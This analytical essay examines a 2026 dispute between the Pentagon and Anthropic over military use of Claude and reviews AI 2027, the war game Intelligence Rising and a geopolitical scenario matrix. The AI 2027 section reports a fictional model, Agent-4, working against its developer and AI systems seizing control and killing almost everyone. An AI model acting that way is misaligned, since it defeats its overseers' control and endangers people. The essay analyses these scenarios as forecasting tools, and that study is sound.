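The Pentagon made awards to four AI developers in 2025 without waiting for a new law, so The Cipher Brief is wrong to claim that the United States would have to pass a bill before putting its technology companies to work for its military. It also claims that China could do this "tomorrow", which confuses the state's power to give companies orders with the military's ability to use what they produce. DeepSeek's models are reportedly part of an effort to modernise Chinese military healthcare, which is far from combat.

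In 2025, CSET researchers published an analysis of more than 2,800 of the Chinese military's AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. They found that many suppliers were private companies and universities rather than traditional state-owned arms makers. This suggests that the military can buy from beyond its usual suppliers, which is one sign of flexibility. The notices can't show whether any unit uses the products, and the most sensitive purchases probably never appear in them.

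An earlier CSET study of Chinese military journals found that their authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Estes names similar problems in the Pentagon. The Chinese authors may have exaggerated to attract funding, but they had little reason to invent weaknesses for foreign readers. The two militaries seem to face much the same obstacles, and the public record doesn't show which is overcoming them faster.

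### What a published strategy can show

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the American defence secretary, signed an AI strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy. The strategy is good evidence of what Hegseth wanted, because a leader who puts speed first has to accept criticism from people who would put safety or cost first. But officers can endorse it without giving up money, staff or authority, so it is poor evidence of what the armed forces will do.

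JPMorganChase gives too much weight to planning documents when it credits China with a "significant head start" in strategic planning because of its 2017 AI plan. A country can plan early and carry out the plan badly. Oxford Insights' scores show how far planning and execution can diverge. Serbia and Egypt both scored 100 for policy capacity, which covers a government's AI vision and its commitment to it, while the United States and China scored 92.5 and Switzerland scored 39. But Switzerland scored 61 for development and diffusion, compared with Serbia's 36.

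Rankings can make the problem worse. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies and opening showcase institutions that raise their scores. An indicator that a government can improve by writing a document is too easy to manipulate. Budgets are harder to fake, and records of use are better still. For Hegseth's strategy, the most useful figure would be the share of AI prototypes that units were still using a year after delivery.

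## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government tried to end all federal use of Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The dispute publicly tested what a state and a frontier developer can do to each other. By December two federal courts had reached opposite results. Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work but could still sell to the rest of the government.

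### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

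In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
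| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders a "supply-chain risk" designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice under two procurement laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, DC |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures challenged in California |
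| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described it as a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

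### What they disagreed about

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

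Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the dispute was more about who would decide on future uses than about any planned use. Accepting the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at first, but other suppliers could then have asked for their own. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's clause, it would have had to rely on laws that it thought were out of date.

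Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as essential and then designating it a danger, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than she suggests, since an unreliable supplier does the most harm when the military depends on it. It is harder to explain why Michael signed a memo on 2 March calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" and then emailed Amodei two days later about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

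### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Lin's case involved the law covering the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

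The law before the appeals court also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised work, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

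The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the laws differed. But it also rejected free speech and due process claims that closely resembled those she had upheld, so the wording of the two laws can't fully explain the disagreement.

Both courts had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivery. Anthropic gave Lin evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down Claude once it was deployed. In mid-March Michael had warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

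That second worry has some basis, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal frequent refusals but might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The same is true of any developer's model, which gives some force to Anthropic's complaint that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

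In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and full courts grant few requests for rehearing. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

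### What the government could do to Anthropic

Ending federal use of Claude was easy at first. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

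Replacing a supplier takes longer than signing a new one. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude. At the end of September, ETV Bharat reported that the removal was still continuing. The lawsuits may have slowed the work, but the delay also suggests that Claude was built into enough systems to be hard to replace.

The designation threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract did. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the damage would have come from losing business with other customers. More than 100 companies asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

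Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit and assumed that the widest restrictions would last, but they did not. Hegseth's ban had covered all business between Anthropic and military contractors, even work unrelated to defence. Lawfare's account of the hearing says a government lawyer told Lin that the ban was "no longer in case". The government also argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that her injunction had protected it. Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November, so the designation had not scared investors away.

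The dispute's effect on hiring is harder to see. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies signed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that it did not hurt the company's standing among potential recruits. But signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, so their support may not mean they would join Anthropic.

The government never used its power to compel Anthropic. Compulsion might have gotten it more copies of an existing Claude model, but training a version without the restrictions would have required willing researchers. Blocking a product is simpler, as with the Commerce Department's June order against Claude Fable 5. Governments can also investigate, as Alabama did with its subpoena to OpenAI. An investigation takes up a company's time and may expose its documents even if no penalty follows.

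### What Anthropic could do to the government

Anthropic could refuse to supply new models, but it could not take back the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had. At the frontier's usual pace of progress, a model that isn't updated falls about 7 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, roughly the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek in September.

How much a refusal hurts the customer depends on who else will sell. If *A* is the value of the refused model, *B* the value of the best model from a willing supplier, and *S* the cost of switching:

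cost of refusal = (A − B) + S

In March OpenAI led the index, so by that measure *A − B* was zero or negative and Anthropic's only leverage was the switching cost. That changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, whose strength in cyber work made it valuable to agencies that defend networks. Anthropic briefed officials before releasing it outside the company. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that court papers call "productive and constructive".

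According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos at about that time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department was defending its ban while one of its agencies was apparently adopting an Anthropic model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted the same contradiction in May.

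Mythos improved Anthropic's position but did not win it the dispute. The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic, and Anthropic was helping the government as well as withholding something from it, having committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Anthropic's general advantage was also brief, since by 1 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly higher on the index than the unofficial estimate for Mythos.

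Suing worked faster than withholding models. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it filed. In April, the appeals court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the other designation. It called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lawsuit therefore protects a company less when the government can point to an ongoing conflict.

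Publicity brought Anthropic both allies and trouble. In *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, Foretek (2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians had urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. But Lin found that Amodei's public criticism led to the punishment. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump has also used the company's own warnings about frontier AI to argue for the Pentagon's side.

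### Are technology companies becoming powers?

In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers. He wrote that they exercise a form of sovereignty by setting the rules in digital spaces that governments do not fully control. One of his examples was Facebook and Twitter suspending Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol that January. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in *Foreign Policy* that states still make laws, levy taxes and control armed forces.

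Parts of the dispute support Bremmer's argument. A private company refused a demand from the world's most powerful military, and seven weeks later senior officials were discussing how to use the company's newest model. Anthropic, not the government, decided who would get Mythos first. The Pentagon also feared that the way a supplier trained its models could affect military operations, a concern it would hardly have about a truck manufacturer.

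The outcome fits Walt's position better. Anthropic's best defence was a federal judge, so one part of the state protected it from another. The government could stop buying within hours and suspend a product within days, whereas Anthropic had no comparable way to punish the government. If Lin had ruled the other way in March, Anthropic might have had to choose between its two limits and billions of dollars of revenue.

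Competition between developers also helped the Pentagon. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to compromise, compel one of the companies to comply, or settle for a weaker model. As a group, American developers may have considerable power over Washington, but each has a strong reason to accept terms that a rival has refused.

### How other governments control developers

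The Chinese government rarely has to argue with a company in public. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and developers must register generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public. In 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Ant had no realistic prospect of getting a court to block that decision within weeks.

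That makes a public refusal like Anthropic's unlikely in China, though a company can still comply slowly or quietly put its own business first, and outsiders would probably not hear about it. The absence of public disputes is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies fear the state, but weaker evidence that they do everything it wants.

The European Union has less control over what developers build, but its legal powers are more predictable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, three times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The company could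 appeal to the EU's courts. But the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the Act could not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives Washington no such powers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

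Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the appeals court, so a company and a government can evidently cooperate on one matter while fighting over another. The timing also raises doubts about how voluntary the accord was. Every company that signed had seen what happened to the one that said no in February, and refusing might have looked risky even though no law required companies to sign.

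### Who can command a model

Analysts usually credit a country with every model its companies build. This is reasonable for comparing research, but it can badly misstate what a government can do. To judge military strength, analysts need to know whether the armed forces already have a copy of a model, whether the developer will supply the next one, and whether the law can force it to.

Suppose three American developers have models that score 100, 98 and 70 on some military task. If the first refuses to supply the Pentagon, the country's best score is still 100, but the best available to the Pentagon is 98. If the second also refuses, the Pentagon's best falls to 70, although no model has got worse. Adding up all three scores would be an even worse measure of military strength than the country's best score, because having three models that do the same job does not make a military three times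 as strong.

Whether Claude counted as American military capability changed several times in 2026, and the answer sometimes differed between offices of the US government. After the September ruling, a Pentagon contractor could not use Claude on the department's work but could use it elsewhere. An analyst who counted Claude as American military capability on 1 February would have had to revise the estimate within a month, even though the model had not changed.

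The opposite error is possible with open-weight models. Kimi K3 counts as a Chinese achievement, but the Pentagon could download it too.

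## How AI 2027 and war games set developers against states

Washington and Anthropic spent much of 2026 reacting to each other's moves. Counting models or chips doesn't show how such exchanges develop, so analysts use scenarios and war games to think them through in advance. A scenario is a written account of how events might unfold. In a war game, people play the rivals, and rules or a referee determine what their moves achieve. Both methods consider capability, intent and organisation together, because the writer or player has to decide what each actor will do with the resources it has.

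The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a widely read example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games that players talk through, and on comments from more than 100 people.

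### The actors in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and other American developers are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails it by about six months in mid-2026. Each company also has to deal with its own government.

| Date in the scenario | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Chinese leadership | Begins merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends most new chips to one site |
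| February 2027 | Chinese leadership | Orders the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model |
| February 2027 | US president | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain, but approves cyberattacks on DeepCent |
| August 2027 | White House | Plans how it could seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, or attack Chinese ones |
| October 2027 | Committee of officials and executives | Chooses whether to keep racing after signs that Agent-4, a later model, is working against the company |

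In AI 2027, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. DeepCent uses almost all of China's share, so it has about half as much compute as OpenBrain. If five Chinese developers had split that share equally, each would have had a tenth as much as OpenBrain. The scenario thus treats state control as an organisational strength that partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

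In AI 2027, theft also helps China, but only briefly. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 from about 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace because it lacks compute, and by August it is two months behind. By then AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster, so a two-month lead equals about four years of research at the ordinary human pace.

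The American government gains control more gradually, through its contract with OpenBrain. It adds security rules, then clearances for staff, and finally a joint committee. OpenBrain cooperates because the executive branch is the only actor that could stop it.

The committee's choice leads to one of two endings. If the committee keeps racing, AI systems with their own goals gain control of both countries and kill almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, OpenBrain builds AI that people can monitor and control, but a small group ends up with enormous power. In AXRP episode 50 (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the geopolitics realistic. The slowdown they wrote lasts only a few months and needs some luck to succeed.

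### Why a likely story is still improbable

Adding detail makes any story less likely. If a scenario depends on ten independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as government involvement, and accepted that many details would be wrong. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the specific goals the team assigned to the AI.

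Choosing the most likely event at every step creates a different problem. Lifland gave the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A writer who always picks the likelier option would never include such an event, but over two years the chance of at least one is about even:

1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 0.52

A scenario can have too few surprises overall even if each month in it looks realistic. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more.

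The title can also mislead, because the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but gave later medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to arrive. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030.

### Grading the technology

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress the scenario describes over 13 months would take 20 months.

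The figure depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged within categories first to stop compute from dominating. That gave 58 to 66 per cent, depending on the type of average. Grouping the predictions is reasonable, but it lowered the figure considerably. Treating all 15 equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

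The accuracy of AI 2027's individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew at 66 per cent of the predicted pace according to the graph the team first published, which contained an error, and at 104 per cent according to a correct one.

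In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. It also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow, so part of the rise may come from the change in what it counted. Small differences in the estimate shift the forecast by months. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

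The AI 2027 team grades its own predictions, which gives it a reason to be generous. But it published the predictions in advance and its calculations afterwards, so others can check the grades. One of the worst scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. An exchange on Second Thoughts clarified that this score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

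### Grading the decisions

Predictions about what governments and companies would do have fared worse. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party starts to nationalise AI research. The AI Futures Project called this section "more of a miss". Its members are not China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects. China's chips are scattered and its developers compete with each other, which supports that judgement.

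Some of the section's estimates of capability held up better. The group still considers 12 per cent a reasonable guess for China's share of world compute, and it found that Chinese developers lagged by about seven months, close to the predicted six. But they had stayed that close without the merger, which the scenario had expected to help maintain China's position.

Pace of progress is a poor way to grade a prediction that a government will nationalise its AI companies. A test score can reach its predicted level six months late, but the government may never nationalise the companies, and calling the prediction "late" assumes that it eventually will.

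American developers were also closer together than the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project estimated that the front-runner led by zero to two months. The size of the lead affects relations with the government, because nobody in the scenario can easily replace OpenBrain, whereas the Pentagon had OpenAI as an alternative when Anthropic refused its terms. The project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer contest, in which two rivals trail OpenBrain by one month.

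The Pentagon acted only partly as *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, it quietly expands its work with the leading developer in late 2026. The real Pentagon wanted frontier models, but it spent that autumn defending its exclusion of Anthropic, one of the two strongest developers. *AI 2027* also predicted that the leading developer's security would withstand criminal gangs and malicious insiders by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is secure against current AI agents.

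Other predictions in AI 2027 are not due yet. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and AI 2027 treats the theft of a second model as a toss-up. Chinese diplomats then seek an arms control treaty in August 2027 but get nowhere. The real governments agreed to a dialogue almost a year before that date, though their talks could also fail.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, offers a little more evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he foresaw American restrictions on chip exports to China but expected them in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. There are too few decisions to check to judge how reliable he is on politics, and his good record on technology doesn't settle the question.

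### Playing Intelligence Rising

A scenario's writers choose every actor's moves, but in a war game, different people make those choices. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed a war game called Intelligence Rising to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

According to the player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team plays the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet. The organisers invite people with experience developing or regulating AI. Teams take actions and negotiate in rounds. In one session that players described online, each team spent "talent" points on research and could take two other actions per turn, using resources such as budget or soft power. The board listed papers and products that research could unlock, and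 a game master judged the other actions.

*Exploring AI futures through role play* reports that an early version of the game was run at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. The facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they reported that races were destabilising, that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of states. In the games, players tried to accumulate researchers, compute and data, and disruption to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it.

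In the war games, American companies and officials also often clashed over autonomous weapons, then reached agreements over policy or resources. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a similar clash but went to court. The facilitators described the pattern only as frequent, so one case doesn't disprove it, but this one shows an outcome that players may have too little reason to try. A player who compromises loses nothing outside the game, while Anthropic had to consider its staff, customers and public promises.

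### Why the same result keeps coming back

The 43 games are not independent observations of the world, because their rules shape the results. For example, if the board consists of technologies to unlock, players will probably try to unlock them. A chip shortage can slow research but not halt it unless a rule allows that.

Suppose that real governments would race half the time, but the game's rules lead players to race 90 per cent of the time. Players would then race in about 39 of 43 games. Playing another hundred games would give a better estimate of how often players race, but not of how often governments would.

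Players can also bring their own assumptions into a game. People who volunteer for a game about AI risk may already expect a race, and an American playing China acts on an American idea of China. Team B accused the CIA of a similar mistake, which it called mirror-imaging. The facilitators became much more worried about a race, and about war between states, after running the games, which shows that the games are persuasive but not that the worry is correct.

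Organisers could test a recurring result by changing one thing at a time, such as letting teams verify each other's promises or having specialists on Chinese politics play China. If races still occurred as often, the rules and the usual players would be less likely to explain them. The exercises behind *AI 2027* helped shape its scenario, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

### Eight possible worlds

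Another method is to consider several possible futures instead of one. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes eight, based on the answers to three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman discuss what Washington should do in each.

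These are the four worlds in which superintelligence is possible.

| World | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as possible |
| Two | Hard | No | Protect the lead, go slowly enough for safety to keep up, and reassure other countries |
| Three | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare the country to withstand AI-enabled attacks |
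| Four | Easy | No | Decide how to use a brief lead, and spread American systems abroad |

*AI 2027* falls between Worlds One and Three. In its scenario, China copies a model in hours, so catching up seems easy, but a shortage of chips makes it hard for China to keep pace afterwards. A government that planned only for World One would concentrate on secrecy and might neglect to defend itself against a stolen model.

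The three questions are linked. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight", which would turn World Two into something like World One. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50 per cent chance that catching up is hard, and a 30 per cent chance that China races. Multiplying these gives World One a 6 per cent chance. If China would be 80 per cent likely to race once superintelligence looked possible, the chance of World One rises to 16 per cent.

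The essay acknowledges that reality lies between the extremes and advises policymakers to think in probabilities. Even so, a choice between racing and not racing does not fit well with the evidence that Beijing has several aims at once. None of the essay's three questions covers what developers will do. It notes that their interests can differ from the country's, but its matrix has no separate place for a company that refuses a military contract or pauses training. *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising are better suited to conflicts between developers and states.

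In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts for predictions and plotted the answers across four possible worlds for 2035. Unlike a matrix alone, the plot shows which worlds the experts expect and how far they disagree, though they could all be wrong.

### Do these exercises encourage a race?

Critics worry that stories about a race make one seem inevitable. Both endings of *AI 2027* start from the same contest, and neither includes a long pause. The authors found a long pause difficult to write, possibly because of their assumptions about China, but readers may conclude that one is impossible. Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give vivid information extra weight, so a gripping story could influence them more than its probability justifies.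 If officials in Washington and Beijing prepare for a race because they expect the other side to, the forecast helps bring about the race.

A scenario's author may also benefit from the policy it supports, as Anthropic would from tighter chip controls. In May 2026 the company published two scenarios of competition with China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) opens by saying that America and its allies must stay ahead, and stresses access to chips. The two futures may still be plausible, but readers should ask which others Anthropic left out.

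Defenders of these exercises answer that people already hold assumptions about a race, and writing them down lets others challenge them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say *AI 2027* is not a recommendation, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Other exercises start from different assumptions. In the "Chinese Surprise" scenario in RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, democratic governments play down China's progress until Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute announce a breakthrough. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years.

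The defence is strongest when readers can see which assumption produces the result and what happens without it. *AI 2027* partly meets that standard, because readers can remove China's nationalisation of its developers and ask whether OpenBrain would still be under pressure. It probably would, since Kimi K3 came within one to six months of the American frontier without nationalisation. The scenario also dated the nationalisation, so its authors could recognise within months that the prediction was wrong. The finding that AI races are destabilising has no date, so nobody can check it in the same way.
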